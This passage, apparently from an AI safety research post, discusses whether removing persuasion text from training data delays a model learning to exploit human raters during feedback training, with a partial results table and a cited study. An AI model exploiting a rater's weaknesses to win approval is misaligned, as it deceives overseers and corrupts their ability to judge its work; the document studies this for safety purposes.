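| Filtered model | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The filter prevents most of the exploitation after light feedback training but very little after heavy training, even though it removed persuasion text equally well in both cases. A researcher who measured only the end of a long feedback run could therefore conclude that persuasion text is irrelevant, when removing it had delayed exploitation. The experiment should measure the human false positive rate at several points during feedback training.

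There is some evidence that text matters more than feedback. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, preference optimisation added almost nothing to what a model had learned from persuasive arguments. But the researchers built the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments, so the model had little new to learn from them. The model also never got feedback from people on its own answers, which is how it would learn a rater's weaknesses.
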